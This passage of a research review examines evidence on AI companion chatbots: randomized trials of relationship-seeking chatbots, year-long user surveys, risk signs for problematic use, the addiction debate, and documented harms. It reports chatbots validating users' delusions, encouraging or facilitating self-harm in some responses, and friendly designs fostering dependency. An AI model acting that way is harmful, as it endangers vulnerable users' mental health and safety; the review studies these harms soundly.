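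Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of it may be the mild regret people feel when any pleasant routine ends, but other evidence suggests a stronger attachment. After the month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect a month later.

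The researchers also gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Within the month-long trial, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions as a whole than to the relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

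Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. The profile is based on whether ratings rose or fell, so someone whose sadness on Fridays rose from very low to fairly low could fit it without being dependent.

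Many people also fitted this profile with a relationship-avoiding chatbot. To isolate the effect of friendliness, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

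There was one extra person with the worrying profile for about every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%, calculated from the published odds ratio). For people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with neither, there was one extra case for about every 11 people, or about 9 points (roughly 27% against 18%). So even in the riskiest combination, about two-thirds of the people with the worrying profile would probably have shown it anyway. The statistical tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach, and the result for relationship-seeking alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline in a two-sided test.

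In this calculation, "harm" also means only a pattern of ratings. The researchers measured well-being separately, with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being, which they combined into scores for emotional and social health. After a month, these scores were about the same for people who had used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who had used relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month.

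These intervals rule out a large average effect of friendliness in either direction, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few users. If the emotional health of one user in 50 fell by one standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the interval.

The topic of conversation had a clearer effect. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also scored almost 9 points higher on reliance. However, the reliance questions were about wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice, which fit conversations about personal problems better than conversations about policy.

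People who discussed emotions for a month had no worse emotional health than people who had only one session, and those who discussed policy did slightly better. The gap between the emotion and policy groups therefore does not necessarily mean that the emotional conversations did damage. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may instead have missed a benefit they could have had from another kind of conversation. As with the goodbyes, the comparison between the two studies was not randomized.

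The trial also kept sessions to roughly the same length, a few minutes a day, and varied the chatbot's friendliness instead. The results therefore show how a chatbot's manner can create attachment in ordinary adults, but not what happens to someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

### Following users for a year

Researchers studying people who already use companion chatbots heavily have mostly had to rely on observational studies that follow them over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

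People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. By then they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after the researchers accounted for how much people had done both at the start. For example, a person might begin with long adventure stories and later rely on one of the characters for comfort.

Heavier use at the start went with heavier use a year later, which went with lower well-being. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the researchers had accounted for earlier well-being and use at follow-up. They estimated the strength of the indirect link by multiplying its two parts. For intensity of use, the estimate was −0.03, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average at the start would be 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later by this route.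 For companionship and confiding, the estimates were −0.02 each. All three estimates are tiny and only just statistically significant.

A second analysis examined whether time spent with other people could explain the link between chatbot use and well-being. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). The indirect link between use and well-being through in-person time was therefore about −0.02 (−0.17 × 0.14). This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, the remaining link between use and well-being was no longer significant.

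But current use, in-person contact and final well-being all came from the same survey, so the data cannot show which changed first. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped going out and started chatting more, and the calculation would still produce a negative path. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Their measure of well-being also includes questions about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so it is almost certain to be partly correlated with in-person contact.

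To address the timing problem, the researchers simulated what people's use might have been between the two surveys and reran the analysis. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to people's use at the start. This supports a negative link but doesn't show that chatbot use lowers well-being, since lower well-being leading to more use could produce the same result.

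Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People who had used chatbots intensively were less likely to return, so the follow-up lost many of its heavy users. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for these differences, but it relies on untestable assumptions about why people left.

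More frequent surveys give a better idea of whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants answered the questions four times in a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to become lonelier afterwards, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

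The survey therefore supports the idea that loneliness leads to chatbot use, and one question provides some evidence that use also leads to loneliness. Even if one clearly came before the other, a third factor could have caused both. Someone who moves to a new city, for example, might download a companion app in the first week and feel lonely only after the novelty of the move wears off. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against drawing firm conclusions.

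### Changes in what Replika users write

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to approximate an experiment using Reddit posts. They identified people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They compared these people with three groups: people who posted in forums about assistant chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

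Replika users might have differed from the others from the start, so the researchers matched them. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from their earlier posts, including how often they posted, which words they used and how often they expressed distress. They then compared people for whom this likelihood was similar. After matching, 1,984 Replika users remained. The researchers also calculated a difference in differences:

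effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

If loneliness rose across Reddit as a whole, for example, it would rise in both groups and cancel out.

The share of posts that expressed loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share that expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships, which the researchers regard as a good sign.

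Of the observational studies here, this one has the most elaborate safeguards against existing differences between Replika users and other people. It is much weaker at ruling out that something happened to users just before they started. In the same researchers' interviews with 18 users of companion chatbots, people had often begun during a period of loneliness or remote work, or when they could not easily turn to others. If someone downloads Replika the week after a partner dies, their posts from the previous year will not reveal the loss, and their later posts will become sadder whether or not the chatbot helps.

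People may also start using Replika long before they first post in a Replika forum. Joining a forum where members discuss loneliness may lead people to write about their own, even if they feel no worse. The results could therefore reflect harm from Replika, a crisis that led people to it, or a forum that prompted them to write about troubles they already had.

### Chatbots compared with people and with a diary

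*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports short-term experiments in which chatbots reduced loneliness. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the reduction as similar to that from talking to another person. This is good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. It fits the finding by Kirk and colleagues that a friendly chatbot briefly lifts people's mood, but neither finding shows that the benefit lasts.

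In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to chat every day with a supportive AI "friend", text another student they didn't know, or write a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

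Unlike the ChatGPT trial, this one had a group with no assigned chatbot, so it directly tests whether a daily chat with AI changes loneliness. The chatbot did not measurably help, but there is no sign that it did harm. It may have looked worse next to texting a stranger because the participants were new students, who have an unusual amount to gain from meeting each other. Li told 404 Media that texting a stranger was a "low tech, simple intervention", though it may not be an option for someone who is housebound or has just moved to a town where they know nobody.

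The two sets of results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly but doesn't change its causes. That would also explain why some people return so often, since their loneliness would come back after each conversation. They could become very heavy users without the chatbot making them lonelier, although the hours they spend with it might still keep them from meeting people.

### The causal claim that survives

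The best-supported claim is that a moderately friend-like chatbot makes ordinary adults more attached to it within a month, and more interested in AI companionship, than a distant one does, without making them healthier or less lonely on average. The evidence comes from a large randomized trial with little dropout, but it is only one trial, and it tested a single model that was already well behind the best at the time.

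The evidence does not establish that long hours of chatbot use cause the loneliness and dependence that heavy users report. In every study that links more use with worse outcomes, people chose how much to use a chatbot, and each result has at least one other possible explanation. The best evidence for reverse causation comes from a survey which found that people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more. The same survey found some signs of harm, so it is plausible that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, but nobody has measured how strong either effect is.

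The trials also do not show that heavy use is safe. They compared averages among research volunteers, who mostly used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. The results make it unlikely that brief daily use causes large harm to the typical adult within a month. They provide very little evidence about the small group of people whose conversations with ChatGPT are mostly emotional, who may differ from trial participants in their circumstances and in what they ask of a chatbot.

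## Which users are at risk, and is time spent a good sign of it?

Time spent with a chatbot is a real but weak sign of problematic use. What people use the chatbot for, and whether they can stop, seem to matter more. Most of the evidence comes from people who answered a questionnaire once, so it is more useful for describing who is struggling now than for predicting who will struggle later.

### How much time spent reveals

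*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but the correlation was only 0.10, which means session length and loneliness shared about 1% of their variation. How often people chatted had no significant link with loneliness.

Time was a better guide to problematic use. The correlation was 0.30 for session length and 0.34 for frequency, which means they accounted for about 9% and 11% of the variation. When the researchers controlled for personality, social networks and problematic use, session length no longer significantly predicted loneliness. People prone to negative emotions were lonelier, as were people with few friends and relatives to turn to.

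Only 1.28% of the participants, about five people, had sessions of more than four hours. The weak links therefore apply to ordinary regular users, and could be stronger or weaker among people who chat for that long.

Liu and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers, to sort participants into seven types.

| Type | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
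|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Low | Average |
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Average | Low |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low to average | Low |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | Average | High |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 15% | Average | High |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |

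The "fulfilled dependent" users had some of the longest sessions and highest scores for problematic use. Yet they were less lonely than average, had adequate social lives, and felt that the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people. The "lonely moderate" users chatted less and scored about as high for problematic use, but they were lonely, socialised little and preferred chatbots to people. Screening by session length alone would identify the fulfilled dependent users before the lonely moderate ones.

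The types are only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people fit their own group much better than a neighbouring one. The average was −0.04, so many participants would have fitted another type about as well. Loneliness was also one of the characteristics that defined the groups, so it is unsurprising that they differed in it. A single survey cannot show whether the fulfilled users will still be content in two years.

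### What people want from the chatbot

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, looked for signs that appear before problems do. In 2024, 149 American adults completed a five-week experiment, at the end of which they rated four motives for using AI: escaping stress or problems, finding company, being entertained, and getting things done. The researchers contacted them again, and 114 answered a survey about problematic use a year after the experiment.

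All four motives predicted it. People who had expressed any wish for escape scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than those who had expressed none, and the difference was about the same for a wish for company. The sample was too small to show whether one motive mattered more than another.

The researchers then compared two possible explanations for these links, how often people used AI and whether they used it for emotional purposes. They measured emotional purpose with two statements, "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties". For each explanation they multiplied two links, both in standard deviations. For people who wanted company, the calculation for emotional purpose was

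(motive → emotional purpose) × (emotional purpose → problematic use) = 0.60 × 0.62 ≈ 0.37.

The total link between the social motive and problematic use was 0.48. Emotional purpose accounted for about 77% of it, and frequency for about 22% (0.10). Emotional purpose also accounted for more than frequency among people with practical motives (94% against 39%). The researchers estimated each explanation separately, so the percentages can add up to more than 100, and they warn that the figures are unstable in such a small sample. People who start with practical tasks such as spreadsheets may later ask the chatbot to calm them down, but the study cannot show such a shift because the researchers did not measure emotional purpose at the start.

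The comparison also favours emotional purpose over frequency in two ways. First, the problematic use scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it "to manage my feelings", so part of the link comes from that overlap. Second, the frequency measure stops at "multiple times per day", so someone who asks two quick questions gets the same score as someone who chats for six hours. Frequency still predicted problematic use on its own, and it remained a predictor, though a smaller one, after the researchers accounted for purpose.

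Suh and colleagues adapted the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale for their survey. They added an item about becoming absorbed and dropped two, on feeling anxious without access and on failing to cut down, because another of their questionnaires included similar questions. The two dropped items are the closest to withdrawal and loss of control, so a high score on the adapted scale is weaker evidence of addiction than one on the original. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. Nobody measured problematic use in 2024, so some of those seven may already have had the problem when they described their motives.

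Of nine personal characteristics, only age was reliably linked to problematic use, with older participants reporting more. Having a mental health condition, being lonely or being impulsive at the start did not predict it, although the researchers consider this inconclusive because 114 people are too few to detect small effects. Problematic use was correlated with loneliness at the time of the final survey (0.29), but barely with loneliness 14 months earlier (0.03). On these figures, screening new users for loneliness would do almost nothing to help a provider predict who would have trouble a year later.

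A much larger survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that the purpose of use matters. It covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Overall, people who used the chatbot more intensively had higher well-being. But the 11.8% who named companionship as their main reason for using it had lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25), and those among them who used it intensively or confided in it a great deal had lower well-being still. Intensity included emotional engagement as well as frequency, so it does not measure hours of use.

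People with fewer friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and they confided more. However, the researchers found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between a small network and low well-being. Weak offline support may therefore help explain who seeks a companion, but it doesn't show whom companionship harms. Participants answered the survey only once, so low well-being could also have led them to seek companionship.

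Asking people their main purpose for using a chatbot misses many who see it as a companion. Almost half of those who did not choose companionship as their main purpose still described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. By contrast, counting anyone who had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship would include 92.9% of the 237 participants who shared their chats.

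### Distressed adults, adolescents and older people

Many adults turn to chatbots when they are struggling, so this use cannot by itself identify a small group at risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had used chatbots for mental health. Distress is, however, associated with problematic use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviewed 37 studies, and all four that examined depression linked it to addiction-like use, though it is unclear which came first.

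The year-long study by Suh and colleagues may understate the risk to distressed people, because they were more likely to drop out. Of those who dropped out, 74% had a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

The largest figures for adolescents come from China. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that 17.14% of 5,057 adolescents met one study's threshold for AI dependence, and 24.19% of 3,843 did so a semester later. Some of the rise could be because the 1,214 pupils missing from the second survey were less likely to be dependent. In a Danish study cited in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, high school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than students who didn't use chatbots.

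Published rates among university students are higher still. In Zimbabwe, 32.7% of 248 undergraduates had "addictive patterns", and *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* reports at least mild maladaptive use in about 38%. The researchers used different questionnaires and cutoffs, and none of these figures is a rate of diagnosed illness. A third of undergraduates may well feel that they rely on ChatGPT too much, but this doesn't mean that a third have a disorder.

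The review of 37 studies lists younger age as a risk factor, whereas Suh and colleagues found more problems among older participants. Both findings could be right for the people sampled. More than half of the 37 studies sampled college or university students. Suh and colleagues had only three participants under 26 and only 14 over 55, so "older" in their study mostly means middle-aged.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. These users scored about 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale that usually runs from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.6 points for people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 for people with relatively many. But among companionship users who used AI equally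 often, loneliness was about 0.75 points higher for each additional point of emotional dependence.

This is the clearest evidence that use and dependence can point in opposite directions. It does not show that AI relieved anyone's loneliness. The researchers surveyed a non-random sample only once, and pensioners willing to try a chatbot may differ from those unwilling to in ways the analysis missed.

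### The dispute over "addiction"

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises chatbot addiction. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gambling and gaming disorders. The American DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study.

The argument for adding chatbots to this family rests largely on what users describe. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts and comments and distinguished escapist roleplay, attachment to a "pseudosocial" companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people keep seeking more information. They used 334 posts and comments from 14 forums, according to Petrova (2026) in *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Shen told CTV News, for CP24's *It's just been my best friend* (2026),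 that the symptoms included constant preoccupation with a chatbot, pain when not talking to it (in one case chest pain), and going back to it after trying to stop.

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, which is less than some contented users spend, but his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two caring sisters and to exclude romance, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. He improved without giving up the chatbot, which suggests that the romance was a bigger problem than the hours.

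Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that behavioural addiction is a useful framework for such relationships. Reports like these show that some people feel unable to stop and are worse off for it. They are of little use for estimating how many, since people who post in forums about chatbot addiction have usually already decided that they are addicted.

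*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that chatbot use should not be called addictive without convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning, which research has not supplied. At least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" already existed when the paper was written, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. The review of 37 studies similarly criticises most scales for presupposing an addiction without testing whether there is one. A questionnaire that asks only about craving and withdrawal will rate every respondent as more or less addicted.

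Distress at losing a chatbot is ambiguous too. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* says users may have addiction-like symptoms, but their distress may also be grief or an expected response to losing a source of support.

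Another objection is that heavy use may be a way of coping. On this compensatory-use view, people go online excessively to meet needs that the rest of their life leaves unmet. In *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this view on 563 chatbot users. People with low self-esteem reported more problematic use, and social anxiety, a wish to escape and enjoyable absorption in the chatbot helped explain the link. The results fit the theory, but they come from a single survey. A coping motive also doesn't rule out addiction, since many people with a drinking problem drink to cope.

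Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, treat addiction as an open question and suggest testing heavy use against the criteria for gaming disorder. A diagnosis would require that people lose control of their use, put it ahead of other important activities, continue despite the harm, and are seriously impaired, for example by losing a job because they can no longer work without AI. This seems the right standard. The existing evidence supports calling some use problematic and saying that a few people have difficulties resembling addiction, but it does not establish a new disorder with a known prevalence.

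To settle this, researchers would have to recruit people who already struggle to stop, interview them clinically and follow them for several years, mainly to see whether the problem lasts. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study of several other behaviours in which excessive involvement was often temporary. If most heavy chatbot users also recover on their own, "addiction" will be the wrong word for most of them. Researchers would also need a comparison group. In the Chinese university study, 83.3% of 30 at-risk students returned to normal use after a six-month exercise programme, but without a control group nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway.

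Experiments could also separate the competing explanations. If the compensatory view is right, people who become less lonely or anxious should use chatbots less. If they kept using them after the need had gone, that would look more like addiction. A person grieving for one particular companion should get little relief from a different chatbot, but any chatbot might relieve a person with something like withdrawal.

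### Benefits that heavy users report

The same people often describe both benefits and dependence. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, cites research based on Reddit posts and interviews with 21 Replika users. The main themes in that research included that AI friends reduce loneliness, are always available, and can become addictive. Participants in the survey by Liu and colleagues valued being able to talk without fear of judgment, and the fulfilled dependent users thought their relationships with other people had improved.

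The most serious claim, which Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research to suggest may be true, is that chatbots sometimes prevent suicide. Chen and colleagues cite a survey by Maples and colleagues in which students who used a companion chatbot reported emotional support. If a student says that a chatbot stopped them from killing themselves, a provider should take that seriously before it shuts the chatbot down or makes it colder. But suicidal crises often pass, and the student cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot. A survey of current users also leaves out people who quit after a bad experience and anyone who died. Such accounts are good evidence that some people find a chatbot valuable in a crisis, but they do little to show whether chatbots reduce suicides overall.

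### Candidate risk signs

The ratings below are for how well each sign distinguishes struggling users from other users, not for whether it causes the struggle. None of the evidence is strong.

| Sign | What the evidence shows | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Long or frequent use | Modest link with problematic use, almost none with loneliness | Moderate for problematic use, weak for loneliness |
| Distress without the chatbot, or trouble limiting use | Goes with loneliness among older users, even at equal frequency; part of what "problematic use" means | Moderate |
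| Depression | Goes with addiction-like use in several studies, but is common among other users too | Moderate |
| Using the chatbot to manage feelings | Stronger link than frequency in one small study with overlapping questions | Weak to moderate |
| Seeking escape or company | Predicted problematic use a year later in the same small study | Weak to moderate |
| Companionship combined with intensive use or much confiding | Lower well-being in one large survey | Weak to moderate |
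| Few friends or relatives to turn to | Slightly more companionship use, but no clear sign that the use is more harmful | Weak |
| Age | Younger people at greater risk in some studies, older people in another | Conflicting |

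## What severe harms have been documented, and among whom?

Few people in the surveys and trials described so far became seriously ill, so most evidence on severe harm comes from other sources, which differ in what they can establish. This evidence concerns three outcomes: delusions that a chatbot reinforces over long conversations, self-harm or suicide after months of confiding in a chatbot, and grief when a company changes or withdraws a companion.

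| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case report by clinicians | That an outcome can occur, in what order events came, and what else might explain it | How common it is, and whether the person would have fallen ill anyway |
| Lawsuit | What a family alleges, often with parts of the chat log | Whether the allegations are true, and what the rest of the log contains |
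| Clinical record study | How many patients had a clinician who noted a link with chatbot use | Patients whom nobody asked, and people who never sought care |
| Survey or collection of posts | What people report, and what tends to go with it | Diagnoses, causes, and rates outside the sample |

### Delusions reinforced over long conversations

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone holds despite evidence against it. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. "AI psychosis" is a popular label for cases that involve chatbots, not a diagnosis. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes one such experience. In April 2025, Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven, who never came.

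*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a woman who developed delusions while using chatbots intensively. She had no history of psychosis, though UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* notes that she had several risk factors for it. Three months later she relapsed and briefly returned to hospital. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

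In other cases, the illness came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after his diagnosis, during treatment that was not working well. His chatbot use therefore cannot have started his psychosis, though it may have made him harder to treat.

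Physical illness, drugs and lack of sleep complicate other reports. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had wrongly told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with a fever, after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes at length. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 41-year-old man who had used AI for long hours at work, but he had also had a previous drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormone or anabolic supplements, and was barely sleeping.

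Two studies searched the records of an entire health service for such cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder and read the matches. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

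Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other two groups. This suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but clinicians may also ask new patients more about recent habits, which could partly explain the difference. Most of the first-episode patients had earlier mental health problems, since 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. The reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three.

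The other study, from Denmark, covered 53,974 psychiatric patients between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots in either study, so both probably missed cases.

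The largest set of personal accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that collected reports of harm through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Almost half of the 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 57% described social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job.

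These accounts are unverified and come only from people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 52 of the 95 first-hand reports but in only eight of the other 90, probably in part because the form for relatives didn't ask about it. The lack of a reported diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases therefore doesn't show that those people had been healthy.

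Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and all 19 treated the chatbot as a sentient being. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so their results describe how such conversations go but can't show how common they are. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on mental health harms and found only seven about AI psychosis, six of which were purely conceptual.

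### Suicide and self-harm after prolonged confiding

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at age 29. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a log of nearly 1,800 pages, written over several months, in which she confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents knew she was anxious, depressed and sleeping badly, but they did not know she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend or her human therapist. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

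Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The log is strong evidence of what Rottenberg told ChatGPT, but not of whether she would otherwise have told someone else. Her parents decided not to sue, so any count based on lawsuits would omit her death.

Other families have sued. Two early cases that drew wide attention concerned Sewell Setzer III, 14, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, who used ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI alleging dependency, delusions and suicide, among other harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one week in October 2026.

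By December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the Lebanese family's case, the father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his 15-year-old son's death. Three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, announced in October concern a 15-year-old's death and other harms to mental health, so the number of lawsuits is not a count of deaths.

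A complaint sets out one side's case, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, for example, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A chat log could confirm that the daughter confided in ChatGPT that night, but showing that the design caused her death would take much more evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found news reports of at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, but it warns that the reports' descriptions of dependency are interpretations by journalists and families, not clinical measurements.

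Morrin and colleagues found four deaths by suicide in their 185 reports, all described by other people, and 11 reports that mentioned suicidal thoughts. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, the researchers confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. Encouraging or facilitating self-harm is a serious failure whether or not the person acts on it. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

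Surveys reach many more people but reveal less about each. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is worrying, but nobody checked their answers against their conversations. Some may have been describing an explicit suggestion, and others a careless reply or a line from a roleplay. The figure also doesn't show how many went on to harm themselves.

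### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

Companies can end a relationship that a user hoped would continue. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than the GPT-4 models they were used to.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues treated these two updates as natural experiments. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

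| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentions of mental health among posts about the loss of an attachment | About 20% | About 15% |

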